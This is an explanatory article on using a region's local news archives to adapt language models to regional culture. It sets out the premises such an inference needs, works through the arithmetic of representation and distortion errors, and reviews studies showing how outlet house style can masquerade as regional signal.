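# Local news media as a stand-in for regional culture when adapting language models

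## Background: culture, local news and ways of adapting a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to generate text by training on a very large body of writing. Such models serve some places better than others, and developers who want one to suit a particular region often turn to that region's news. For example, a developer might have a general-purpose model, a province that the model serves badly, and ten years of the province's newspapers. The model writes the local language fluently enough, but it names public offices that do not exist there, misinterprets local expressions, and gives advice about weddings and funerals that sounds foreign to the people who asked. Adapting the model with the newspapers might fix all of these problems or only some. The same problem arises at other scales, so "region" here means the place whose people the developer has in mind,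 whether a country or a state, province or city within one. Local news media are the newspapers, broadcasters and news sites that work from a region and address mainly its residents.

Missing training text is part of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that performance tends to decline in languages that make up less of the training data. But a model can also give wrong answers about a place when it has plenty of text about it. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) give the example of the question "When does the school year start?" A model will answer September, which is wrong in Australia, India and Japan. They argue that the model has probably learned the right answer for many countries, but not which answer belongs to which country. A newspaper archive could help with either problem, by supplying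 missing facts or by linking facts to a place.

### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows got a low probability, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, so that this token would get a higher probability next time. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) defines the objective as maximising the sum, over every position in the text, of the logarithm of the probability of the token that came next.

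Any information a language model contains about a region is a by-product of predicting text. If most of its training text continues "the school year starts in" with "September", the model will mostly do the same, even though nobody wrote a rule about school terms.

Pretraining is the first and largest round of this training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Our developer cannot repeat that, and starts from a model someone else has already trained. The developer can then use the newspapers for continued pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval.

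### Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

Continued pretraining further trains an existing model to predict the next word, using new text such as a news archive. It takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. The Macedonian developers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta, and trained it on one pass through their corpus using four graphics processors.

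Researchers at Linköping University and the publisher Bonnier News have done what the developer in the example has in mind. *Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026) started from 21.7 million Swedish articles published between 1991 and 2026 by Bonnier titles, including local newspapers. The text was professionally edited but still needed a lot of cleaning. Old articles had picked up stray links and other unwanted text as they moved between computer systems, and sister papers had run one another's stories, which left many near-duplicates. Cleaning removed almost a third of the articles, leaving 14.6 million, or 8.5 billion tokens.

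Training a model only on news can also make it lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in text resembling the model's original training data. Borggren and colleagues tested mixtures in which computer code, English text and general Swedish text each made up a tenth of the tokens, so the most varied mixture was 70 per cent news.

A provincial news archive is a small source of text for adapting a language model, but not unreasonably small. The Swedish articles average about 580 tokens. A daily that printed fifty articles of that length every day for ten years would yield roughly 106 million tokens before cleaning, and a handful of such papers perhaps half a billion. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used 784 million tokens to add knowledge of Hong Kong to an existing model, and lists comparable projects for Taiwan, Japan and Southeast Asia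 that used between 35 billion and 200 billion.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with answers. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), a case study on a French dialect, distinguishes continued pretraining, which uses unlabelled text, from supervised fine-tuning, which needs labelled examples for a particular task. To fine-tune on the newspapers, the developer would have to turn articles into questions and answers, such as which office issues fishing licences. The result would depend more on the developer's judgement, because someone has to choose the questions and decide what counts as a good answer. Many projects use both methods in sequence. The Macedonian developers trained on raw text first and on instructions afterwards, which makes sense because continued pretraining can damage a model's ability to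 follow instructions.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, a search system finds relevant articles and passes them to the model together with the question. This suits facts that change, such as the name of the mayor or the price of a bus ticket, because the developer can update the archive without training anything. Readers can also check the article behind an answer. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, acknowledge these advantages but add that the model still has to separate relevant material from irrelevant. Otherwise, they warn, a source may "merely make a weak claim look documented". For example, a 2017 article about bus fares is a genuine source but a poor basis for an answer about current fares. Retrieval also helps only when the search finds something, whereas further training can change the model's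 wording and default assumptions on any subject.

### What "culture" covers

The developer wants the model to fit the province's culture. Culture here means the knowledge, practices, norms and values that members of a group largely share and use to understand one another.

A funeral shows how knowledge, practices, norms and values differ. Residents' knowledge includes where the cemetery is and how soon after a death the burial normally takes place. Bringing food to the house is a practice among neighbours. The norms are that colleagues of the dead person should attend and that nobody should discuss the inheritance that day. Values underlie these, such as how much weight people give to family duty when it conflicts with work.

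*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) draws similar definitions from anthropology and the social sciences. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The paper defines knowledge as information that people acquire through education or practical experience, norms as rules or principles that govern behaviour, and values as beliefs and desirable goals that people rank by importance. It also gives examples of how local culture can be, such as tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. A model that gives one answer for the whole country will therefore be wrong for many people there.

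The word "largely" in the definition also matters, because people who share a culture can still disagree about its practices. Neighbours at the same funeral, for example, may disagree about who should have come. Hershcovich and colleagues describe culture as patterns of meaning and practice that people learn, share and contest, and they stress that people take part in several overlapping traditions at once.

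A developer cannot load a culture from a file. Language models train on text, and much of culture is not text. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of more than 50 papers, lists images, food, artefacts, social interaction and levels of politeness among the places where culture appears. People also seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted.

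Anthropologists distinguish thin from thick description, a contrast that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) brought into the discussion of language models. A thin description is an outsider's statement that people of a certain kind believe or do a certain thing. A thick description adds the setting and the people's own explanation of what they are doing. For example, "Neighbours bring food to a bereaved house" is a thin description, and a thick one would also explain why one family's dish would cause offence and how everybody present would know. Digital text rarely contains all of that context.

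### Proxies for culture

Researchers who cannot measure something directly often measure a substitute, or proxy. Adilazuarda and colleagues examined 90 papers on culture in language models, published between 2020 and 2024, and found that none explicitly defined culture, so the definition was implicit in the choice of data. The proxy for culture was a geographical region in 37 papers, a language in 35, and both in 17.

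The survey distinguishes demographic proxies, which identify a group of people, from semantic proxies, which identify a subject such as food, kinship or values. A paper can use both, for example by testing a model on one country's festivals. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values, partly because large values surveys already had questions that could be used.

The field has grown a great deal since that count. In the newest survey, *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) read and labelled 378 papers. Language was the main proxy in 72.8 per cent of them, geography in 22.2 per cent and something else in the remaining 5 per cent. The 2024 survey covered only text models and how they represent culture, while the newer one also covers translation, images and methods for improving systems, so the difference in their figures may not mean that researchers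 have abandoned regions for languages. Language and place dominate in both surveys.

Coverage is also thin. Chakraborty and colleagues examined the 50 papers that used geography and compared no more than ten groups. About half of these included the United States and India. Of the 79 countries and regions covered, 70 appeared in five papers or fewer, so a developer working on a single province will find little earlier research to build on. Chakraborty and colleagues also caution that language, region and nationality capture different aspects of culture, and that using them can make a culture look fixed and uniform. Bagheri Nezhad calls proxies partial windows that are useful as long as nobody treats them as complete.

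Using local news to represent a culture relies on two proxies. The region stands in for the culture, and the region's press stands in for the region. Developers do not always spell out such steps. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), on a Slovene model, calls continued pretraining necessary to improve a model's "understanding of the target language and culture". The phrase groups language with culture, as if the same text would teach a model both. Whether it does depends on several premises that need separate testing.

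### Why developers reach for news

Local news is attractive as training data mostly for practical reasons. Newspapers publish a lot of text every day, for decades. One publisher may own a whole archive, so a developer can settle the rights in a single negotiation. Editors have also already gone over the prose. The *CantoneseLLM v2* developers lacked such material. Cantonese has long been used mainly in informal settings, which they say affects the quality of the text they can find and could make the model worse. In their training data, material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained about five times as much written Chinese as Cantonese.

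News articles also come with a date and a place of publication. The dates let a developer favour recent reporting or keep the last year aside for testing. Mukherjee and colleagues used a corpus of roughly 27 million English-language news articles from four continents, each with its year, web address and country of origin. They trained models with the address, country and continent written at the top of each article, so that the models could learn to connect what an article reports with where it came from.

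A provincial newspaper also names many schools, courts, hospitals, football clubs, roads and officials that hardly appear anywhere else. Mukherjee and colleagues chose news for their test questions because it mentions many local institutions and because a checker can trace each item to its source. Social media and surveys also provide evidence about a region, but they rarely combine all these advantages.

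### Perplexity and the World Values Survey

After training, the developer needs to know whether the model has changed in the right direction. Two measures are common in this field, and they assess very different things.

Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts a text; lower means a better fit. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

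where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. The sum is the same one that training tries to maximise. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20, as though it were choosing blindly among twenty equally likely words each time. The test text must be new to the model, or the score will reward memory. Mukherjee and colleagues kept back 1,000 articles per continent for this purpose and left the labels out of the calculation, so that a model could not gain by predicting the word "Japan" in a heading. Perplexity on held-out newspaper articles tells the developer how well the model fits the newspaper. It contains no information about what readers believe.

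Researchers commonly study beliefs with the World Values Survey, in which interviewers put the same questionnaire to national samples. According to the European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*, the survey has covered more than 90 countries since 1981, on subjects including beliefs, democratisation, religion, gender equality and well-being. An eighth round began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. For the seventh round, the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* describes a file that combines data from the two projects, with more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions.

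To test a model, researchers ask it the survey's questions. In one prompt that Adilazuarda and colleagues reproduce, the model is asked whether people in a named country believe that claiming government benefits to which you are not entitled is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. The researchers compare the model's choice with the answers that people in that country gave. The comparison works best for whole countries. The joint file combines 102 surveys, with an average of about 1,500 respondents each. If the developer's province holds a tenth of the national population, a sample that mirrors the country would include about 150 people from the province.

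## The argument from local news to regional culture, premise by premise

The developer has perhaps 150 survey respondents from the province and half a billion tokens of its newspapers, so there is an obvious reason to rely on the newspapers. The inference from those newspapers to the province's culture can be modeled on work that uses language as a proxy for culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared models' answers with those of survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. It explicitly assumed that a language can stand in for its dominant culture and that a culture mostly produces its records in one dominant language. It also named exceptions. French is used in Senegal as well as in France, though writing from France gets more attention, and some Egyptians give their opinions online in English, so a corpus of Arabic misses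 those opinions.

Local news needs more assumptions than that, because a newsroom stands between the residents and the text.

### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. Place: the outlet's content is about the region and for the people who live there.
2. Reflection: what the outlet prints matches what residents say, know or hold.
3. Exposure: residents follow the outlet. The argument needs this only if the claim runs through what people consume.
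4. Independence: no government or distant owner fixes the content.
5. Representation: each group's share of voice, meaning its proportion of the people whom the news quotes or represents, resembles its share of the population.
6. Learning: training gives the model the culture in the text, rather than the outlet's topics or its house style (its own habits of wording and layout), and later training does not erase it.

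If all of these premises hold, a model adapted with the outlet's text should fit the region's culture. A newspaper can easily meet some of them but not others.

A local newspaper's content is not always local. A provincial daily may fill half its pages with agency reports from the capital, or write partly for readers elsewhere (see "Whether local news reflects the people it serves"). Ma, Datta and colleagues (2022) used *EnCBP*, a collection of English news paragraphs labelled by the outlet's country or US state, and found that models distinguished between countries better than between states. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because local outlets write for a national audience. Retrieval can also bring in news from elsewhere. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models gave local users in nine countries a smaller share of domestic news than the average search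 engine did. A developer can avoid this by searching only the province's own archive instead of letting the model search the open web.

Local news has to reflect each group it covers: if the paper reports what farmers think of a new reservoir, farmers should actually think that. News also favours the unusual. The paper reports a funeral when somebody famous has died or a fight has broken out, but not the forty ordinary funerals that month, with the food and the silence about the inheritance. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* that reports from different parts of the world emphasise different goals, motives and methods when they describe the same events. So journalists in different places write differently, but their readers may not differ in the same way, a question that also belongs under "Whether local news reflects the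 people it serves".

The most common unnecessary premise is exposure, the assumption that residents read the local news. A newspaper with few readers can still accurately record how residents talk at a council meeting. Readership matters when someone claims that residents think a certain way because of what they read (see "Media consumption as a guide to what people think").

Independence belongs in the argument because the developer seldom has a good survey to check whether a newspaper's content matches what residents think. The developer relies instead on something that connects the content to residents, such as reporters who live among them or readers who can cancel. A ministry or a distant owner can break that connection even if residents' views stay the same (see "When governments or owners decide what is printed"). A newspaper whose content a ministry dictates could still match those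 views, so independence is not strictly necessary for a match.

A newspaper can also quote everyone accurately but quote mostly officials, which would satisfy reflection but not representation. News writers may be atypical too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) notes that a relatively homogeneous set of authors writes most newswire. Within a country, the region that dominates the media can stand in for the rest. *Common to Whom?* (2026) found that models favour the practices of central and northern India when a question names no region, and lists the dominance of Hindi-language media among the likely causes (see "Dominant voices and stereotypes").

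The learning premise is about the model, so it can fail even with a perfect archive. In the data of Ma and colleagues, all the British text came from the BBC and all the Canadian text from a single outlet, so a model that seems to recognise British writing may be recognising the BBC's house style. To control for topic, they chose articles on the same five subjects everywhere and masked the names of countries and states, but these steps do not remove house style (see "Regional language and local facts: what models learn from news"). The premise can also fail when a developer trains a model on the archive and then on general instructions, because the later training may overwrite some of what the model learned from the archive (see "Values and norms: what happens when models are trained on regional text").

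This premise is hard to test because a model's answers to survey questions can change for reasons unrelated to culture. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) proposes checking for this with a ratio. The numerator is the variation in a model's answers across random seeds, the numbers that initialize its random choices, plus the variation across prompt wordings. The denominator is the variation between models, which researchers would like to interpret as cultural. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the signal, and the paper reports substantial failures of this kind. A developer who sees the adapted model's answers shift by a few points should therefore first measure how much they shift when only the wording of the question changes.

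### News as a mirror and news as an influence

A newspaper can resemble its readers because they shape it or because it shapes them. People often treat these two explanations as one, although they need different premises and different evidence.

On the mirror route, local newspapers reflect residents' habits, interests and views. Pollock's *The Community Structure Model and the Communications Media* describes a research programme that studies the impact of society on media rather than the reverse. According to *Community Structure Approach*, a list of such research from The College of New Jersey, researchers correlate the demographics of cities with the way newspapers cover critical issues. One plausible mechanism is newspapers' financial incentive to match their readers' preferences. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) estimates that consumer preferences account for roughly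 20 per cent of the variation in the political slant of US dailies, which is a real influence but leaves most of the variation to other causes.

Researchers in the same programme have disagreed about whose interests media coverage reflects. TCNJ's *Communication studies professor says social inequality is mirrored in the media* (2012) recounts that earlier work treated media as "guard dogs" for elites, while newer studies emphasise coverage that follows the interests of the poor, the unemployed and other vulnerable groups. Each view could be right for different cities.

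The influence route starts from what people watch and read. Its best-known theory, cultivation analysis, is about television. In a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), George Gerbner and colleagues hypothesize that people who spend more time watching television are more likely to see the real world in terms of the images and values on the screen. Researchers test this by comparing the beliefs of heavy and light viewers from the same demographic groups, and they call the difference the cultivation differential. According to *Audience Research*, an encyclopedia entry from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, the most common conclusion is that television makes a small but significant contribution to heavy viewers' beliefs.

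Crime coverage illustrates the difference between the routes. According to the same entry, crime is at least ten times as frequent on American prime-time television as in reality. That makes television a very poor record of crime, but it might be a rather good guide to what viewers believe, since Gerbner and colleagues associated heavy viewing with exaggerated ideas of how violent society is. Similarly, a model trained on provincial papers that lead with burglaries every week may learn a false burglary rate but a fairly accurate picture of what regular readers fear.

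Gerbner's project also separated tasks that the inference from news to culture merges. One group of studies examined the institutions that produce the messages, another catalogued the messages, and a third questioned viewers. Training a model on a news archive at best catalogues the messages, without questioning the audience.

Both routes can operate at once. Gerbner and colleagues call the question of which comes first misleading, because viewing shapes people's outlooks and is also a stable part of them. A developer who only wants predictions may not need to settle that question. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) describes media diet models, which are language models trained on the outlets a group follows and used to predict that group's survey answers. The predictions were better where people followed the news closely.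 That fits the influence route, but people also pick outlets that already agree with them, and Chu and colleagues say their studies do not measure causality.

Whether a newspaper reflects local opinion or shapes it starts to matter when something changes. Suppose a new owner moves the province's main daily sharply to the right. If the paper had reflected opinion, the developer should now distrust its recent issues as evidence of what residents think. If it had shaped opinion, its readers may move right too, and recent issues could remain a decent guide to their views, though not to the views of residents who never read it.

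### What each target needs

News might stand in for four things: language use, factual knowledge, opinions, and values and norms. In the province, examples of each would be the local word for a bread roll, which office issues fishing licences, what residents currently think of the reservoir, and whether a colleague ought to attend a funeral. Opinions concern particular questions and can change within a month, while values and norms usually last longer.

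The 2022 paper by Hershcovich and colleagues divides the subject slightly differently, into linguistic form and style, common ground (the knowledge that people can assume others have), values, and "aboutness" (what people care to talk about). It has no separate category for opinions. Aboutness applies to all four targets, and in a newspaper the editor decides it. People in a province may talk mostly about football and the price of feed while their daily paper covers the assembly.

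The argument needs the fewest premises for language use. The text has to come from the region, and its wording has to resemble the residents' own. Ma and colleagues explicitly adopt this resemblance as a hypothesis about mainstream outlets. The hypothesis is more plausible for vocabulary than for manners. Hershcovich and colleagues give the example of an offer of help, which a Polish speaker can phrase as a command but an English speaker should phrase as a question. News reports contain few such offers. Representation also matters where groups within the region speak differently, because the local newspaper will probably print the prestigious variety.

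For factual knowledge, reflecting the region mostly means reporting it accurately. A paper can print the right address for the licence office whether it quotes a fisherman or the minister, so an unrepresentative choice of voices rarely makes a single fact wrong, although it affects which facts the paper reports. Independence matters for facts that somebody wants to hide. Retrieval makes the learning premise easier to meet here, because the model has to use an article correctly but doesn't have to absorb it.

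Inferring residents' opinions from local news requires far more assumptions, and these depend on the route. On the mirror route, where news reflects opinion, the developer has to assume everything except exposure. On the influence route, where news shapes opinion, the developer doesn't have to assume independence, since propaganda can persuade people, or place, since residents may get their views from a national broadcaster. But the developer does have to assume exposure and an audience that resembles the population.

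The argument needs the same premises for values and norms as for opinions, but two of them are harder to satisfy. Local news is less likely to reflect values and norms, because reporters have little reason to print what everybody takes for granted. A model is also less likely to learn them, because it has to pick up rules that the text only implies.

| Target | Place | Reflection | Exposure | Independence | Representation | Learning |
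|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language use | yes | yes | no | rarely | where groups speak differently | yes |
| Factual knowledge | yes | yes, as accuracy | no | for facts that somebody wants to hide | for breadth of coverage | yes, but less with retrieval |
| Opinions, by the mirror route | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Opinions, by the influence route | no | no | yes | no | of the audience, not the people quoted | yes |
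| Values and norms, by the mirror route | yes | yes, and hard to satisfy | no | yes | yes | yes, and hard to satisfy |
| Values and norms, by the influence route | no | no | yes | no | of the audience, not the people quoted | yes, and hard to satisfy |

Success on one row is therefore weak evidence for success on another. Bagheri Nezhad similarly criticizes tests that look cross-cultural but cover only a narrow part of culture, such as local trivia. A model may correctly answer questions about a province's fishing regulations and still be unable to describe its people's views.

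### How large the error can be

For opinions on the mirror route, simple arithmetic shows what happens when reflection or representation fails. Take a practice of which some residents approve, and divide the residents into groups. Let *p* be a group's share of the population and *a* the proportion of the group that approves. Let *w* be the group's share of voice in the news and *b* the rate of approval among the views that the news prints from that group. The true approval rate *T* and the news estimate *N* are

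$$T = \sum p\,a \qquad\qquad N = \sum w\,b$$

where each sum runs over all the groups. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and taking away the sum of *wa*, splits the error into two parts:

$$N - T = \underbrace{\sum (w-p)\,a}_{\text{voice error}} + \underbrace{\sum w\,(b-a)}_{\text{distortion error}}$$

Voice error comes from quoting groups out of proportion, which is a failure of representation. Distortion error comes from printing a group's views in proportions that differ from those within the group, which is a failure of reflection. A government that controls a newspaper can cause either error. The formula covers only what the newspaper prints, so if a model trained on it gives a third figure, the additional gap is a failure of learning.

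Survey researchers have long separated representation errors, which arise in generalising from the people observed to the population, from measurement errors, which arise in getting from the data to what the researcher wants to know. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar division to digital traces, the posts and clicks from which researchers try to infer what a population thinks. It warns that researchers can misread traces because the people who left them weren't answering a standard question, and that the number of traces is not the number of people. Both warnings apply directly to news. For example, if a developer counts quotations, a mayor quoted once in each of 400 articles counts 400 times. News adds another difficulty because reporters decide who leaves a trace at all.

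Suppose two regions, A and B, each have a majority group of 70 per cent and a minority of 30 per cent. In region A, 80 per cent of the majority and 20 per cent of the minority approve of the practice, so the true approval rate is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 per cent. In region B, 60 per cent of the majority and 20 per cent of the minority approve, so the true rate is 48 per cent. Assume for now that the papers report every group's views faithfully, so all the error is voice error.

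| | True approval | News estimate if both presses quote the groups 90 to 10 | News estimate if A's press quotes them 50 to 50 and B's 95 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 62% | 74% | 50% |
| Region B | 48% | 56% | 58% |
| A minus B, in points | +14 | +18 | −8 |

If both regions' presses quote the majority nine times out of ten, the coverage gives the wrong level of approval for each region but still ranks the two correctly. If A's press gives the groups equal space and B's hardly quotes the minority, the ranking reverses and B appears more approving, even though every quotation is accurate.

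With two groups, the voice error is the majority's excess share of voice multiplied by the gap in approval between the groups. In the 90-to-10 case, that is 0.2 × 60 = 12 points for region A and 0.2 × 40 = 8 points for region B. If the groups agreed, the error would be zero however unequal the quoting was, so unequal voice causes the largest errors on questions that divide a region.

Distortion can add to this error or hide it. Suppose region A's press quotes the groups 90 to 10 but prefers critics of the practice, so that two-thirds of the majority views it prints are approving, when the true share is four-fifths. The news estimate is then 0.9 × 66.7 + 0.1 × 20, or 62 per cent, which is exactly right. A developer who checked only that figure against a survey would conclude that the newspaper was an excellent proxy, but on the next question the two errors might push the estimate in the same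 direction and make it wrong.

### Comparing regions and matching one region

The apparent difference between two regions equals the true difference plus the difference between their errors. Here the true difference is 14 points. In the 90-to-10 case, the errors are +12 and +8, so the apparent difference is 18 points. In the other case, they are −12 and +10, so the apparent difference is −8 points and the ranking is reversed. The ranking stays correct as long as the errors are similar enough, even if both are large.

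Survey methodologists treat this as a separate problem. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, proposed the concept of comparison error for it, and Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys*, set the goal of minimising error both within each population and across populations. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, spell out the conditions. The samples must represent their populations equally well (representation equivalence), and the questions must capture the same thing with similar precision in each place (measurement equivalence). They illustrate representation equivalence with an online survey of incomes in countries where poor people's access to the internet varies. Some of the income differences such a survey finds can come from who was online. Similarly, if two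 regional presses had different habits of quoting, those habits would look like differences in regional culture.

Even if the papers in two regions quote each group in the same proportions, the news can rank the regions wrongly. In a region C, with groups of the same sizes, 55 per cent of the majority and 45 per cent of the minority approve. Its true rate is 52 per cent, above region B's 48. If both presses quote the groups 90 to 10, estimates from the news would be 54 per cent for C and 56 for B, reversing the true order. The resulting errors have to be similar, and they depend on how divided each region is as well as on whom its papers quote.

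A developer who wants a model to match one province cannot count on errors cancelling between regions. If the estimate for that province is off by 12 points, the model will be off by 12 points about its users. The voice error and the distortion error must therefore both be small, or cancel each other on every question that matters. One repair is to weight each group's printed views by its census share, which replaces *w* with *p*. This removes the voice error but not the distortion error. The developer must know which group each speaker belongs to, and reweighting cannot help with groups the newspaper never quotes. Leitgöb and colleagues also warn that such reweighting in surveys can leave bias in place or even introduce it.

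## Regional language and local facts: what models learn from news

Reweighting can correct how much each group's views count, but a model still has to learn something regional from the text. Language use and factual knowledge are the easiest areas in which to test whether it does, because they depend least on whom a newspaper quotes. If training on the province's news archive does not teach a model the local word for a bread roll or which office issues fishing licences, it probably won't teach the model local funeral customs.

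### Telling places apart by their news

A model can learn regional language from news only if the news contains a regional signal, meaning any pattern that lets a reader or a model tell which region a text comes from. In 2022, Ma and colleagues looked for such a signal in EnCBP, their collection of English news paragraphs. The models they used are now several generations old, but the study's design is still useful because they removed most of the easy clues to a text's region.

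The researchers collected articles published from January 2020 to June 2021 in five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and India) and four US states (New York, California, Georgia and Texas). The articles covered five subjects: global warming, abortion, immigration, the social safety net and mandatory vaccination. The researchers masked place names and dropped paragraphs that mentioned people or organisations found mainly in one place's press. They then sampled 2,000 of the remaining paragraphs for each place, using 1,600 for training and 200 for the final test.

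The best classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, scored an F1 of 82.96 out of 100 for identifying a paragraph's country and 73.96 for identifying its state. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a place with the share of that place's paragraphs it finds. Both scores are far above random guessing, which would score about 20 with five countries and 25 with four states.

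Residents could also often recognise local news. Ma and colleagues hired people living in each country or state, showed them two paragraphs at a time, and asked whether the first, the second or both came from local outlets. Guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time, while residents' accuracy ranged from 58.67 per cent in Canada to 81.33 per cent in New York. On average they did slightly better with the states (72 per cent) than with the countries (67 per cent), the reverse of the classifier's result. With only 50 paragraphs per place, this reversal may be chance, or the classifier may have used a clue to the country that residents missed.

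### House style

The outlet may have been that clue. All the British paragraphs came from the BBC, and Australia, India and Canada also had one outlet each, so the data cannot separate those countries from their outlets' house styles. Only the United States and the four states had three outlets each. The test paragraphs came from the same outlets as the training paragraphs, so a classifier that memorised each outlet's habits would have done very well.

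Some of the differences that Ma and colleagues found by reading the paragraphs look like house style. In the British text, quotations usually came before "she said" or "he said", and in the American text they came after. That could be a national habit, but editors also set such rules for whole newsrooms. Other differences concern subject matter. Texan paragraphs on immigration often used the word "border", which reflects Texas's location more than how Texans speak. The five subjects were also unevenly spread. Mandatory vaccination was the subject of 768 of Georgia's 2,000 paragraphs, compared with 254 of Texas's, so a classifier that recognised only the subject would have favoured Georgia over Texas by three to one for those paragraphs.

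The perplexity results raise the same doubt. Ma and colleagues trained nine copies of the language model BERT, each on paragraphs from one place, and measured how well each copy predicted test paragraphs from all nine. BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, so its perplexities are not comparable with those of models that predict the next word. Eight of the nine copies predicted their own place's text best, but the Georgia copy had a higher perplexity on Georgian text (20.25) than on text from the national US outlets (19.21).

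However, some texts are easier than others for any model to predict, so it is fairer to check which copy predicts each text best.

| Test text | Outlets | Perplexity of the copy trained on the same place | Best copy from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 14.09 | 22.98 (New York) |
| Australia | 1 | 21.82 | 25.08 (United States) |
| India | 1 | 23.91 | 24.45 (California) |
| Canada | 1 | 23.30 | 21.82 (New York) |
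| United States | 3 | 22.80 | 19.21 (Georgia) |
| New York | 3 | 20.53 | 21.44 (Georgia) |
| Georgia | 3 | 20.25 | 22.98 (New York) |
| California | 3 | 23.80 | 21.22 (New York) |
| Texas | 3 | 23.83 | 20.97 (Georgia) |

By this comparison, a copy from somewhere else predicts a place's news better than the home copy in four of the nine cases. For example, the Georgia copy predicts national US news better than the copy trained on it. The home copy does best for three of the four places with a single outlet but only two of the five with three outlets, and its largest advantage by far is on the BBC's text. House style would produce this pattern, but nine places are too few to prove it, and the BBC's text may be distinctive partly because it is British.

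For *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets and found that only about 3 per cent differed from their outlet in political leaning. A classifier could therefore score well by identifying the outlet from its style and assigning the outlet's usual leaning. To prevent that, they excluded 12 outlets from training and tested the classifier on articles from those outlets.

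Baly and colleagues also tried two ways of making a model ignore the outlet. One adds a second classifier that predicts the outlet, and adjusts the model until those predictions fail. The other trains the model on sets of three articles, so that it treats an article as more similar to one with the same leaning from another outlet than to one with a different leaning from the same outlet. Neither method transfers easily to regions. If a province has only one newspaper, removing every trace of the outlet also removes every trace of the province. The three-article method would need an outlet that publishes in several regions.

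Without such checks, a classifier can fail at its task. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for detecting misinformation, tested a classifier trained on data in which every true article came from Reuters. The researchers collected 100 articles each from Reuters and *The New York Times*, and falsified half of them by changing names, negating verbs and altering figures. The classifier could not distinguish the falsified articles from the real ones, but its results differed between the two outlets.

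One newspaper's house style does not always stop a classifier from working on other newspapers. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts French articles into seven newspaper desks, such as economics. *Le Monde* supplied 37.8 per cent of the training articles, so the classifier might have learned that paper's style. It still reached an F1 score of 0.799 out of 1 on 2,100 articles from four outlets absent from the training data, and rebalancing that data barely changed the score (0.802). Desks are probably easier to classify than regions, because many newspapers write about economics and few write from any one province.

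The developer in our example could run a similar test on five provincial papers by training the model on four and measuring its perplexity on the fifth. If the model improves more on the fifth paper than on a paper from the neighbouring province, it has learned something that the province's papers share. If it improves only on the four papers it trained on, it has probably learned their house styles.

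Another weakness of labelling text by its outlet's location is that much of what a regional paper prints could have come from anywhere that shares the language. *Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (2024) describes a collection of sentences from newspapers in Argentina and Spain, each labelled with its newspaper's country. Human annotators identified the correct country only 54.90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Researchers later relabelled part of the collection and added a third option, "both or neither".

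Regional varieties of English can also be hard to tell apart outside news. In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), a native speaker of British English and a native speaker of Indian English sorted online reviews by country. Their agreement was 0.191 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were more consistent about Indian English than about Australian and British English, which overlapped heavily.

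The regional language in a newspaper is probably concentrated in a minority of its sentences. In half a billion tokens of training text from the province, the local word for a bread roll may appear only a few hundred times, while most of the archive is ordinary news prose.

### Telling the model where an article comes from

A developer can show a model where each article comes from by writing the place at the top. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization*, tested this by training 31 models from scratch on English news from 17 countries on four continents. The models were small, with half a billion or one billion weights, and each was trained on 41.9 billion tokens, so differences between them do not come from the amount of text. Some were trained on the articles alone, and others on articles with labels giving the web address,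 country and continent.

Models trained on a single continent's news predicted new articles from that continent better if they were trained with labels. When the researchers left the labels off the test articles, these models performed about as well as models trained without labels. A developer who trains with labels must therefore also supply one when the model is in use, for example by adding the user's province to every question.

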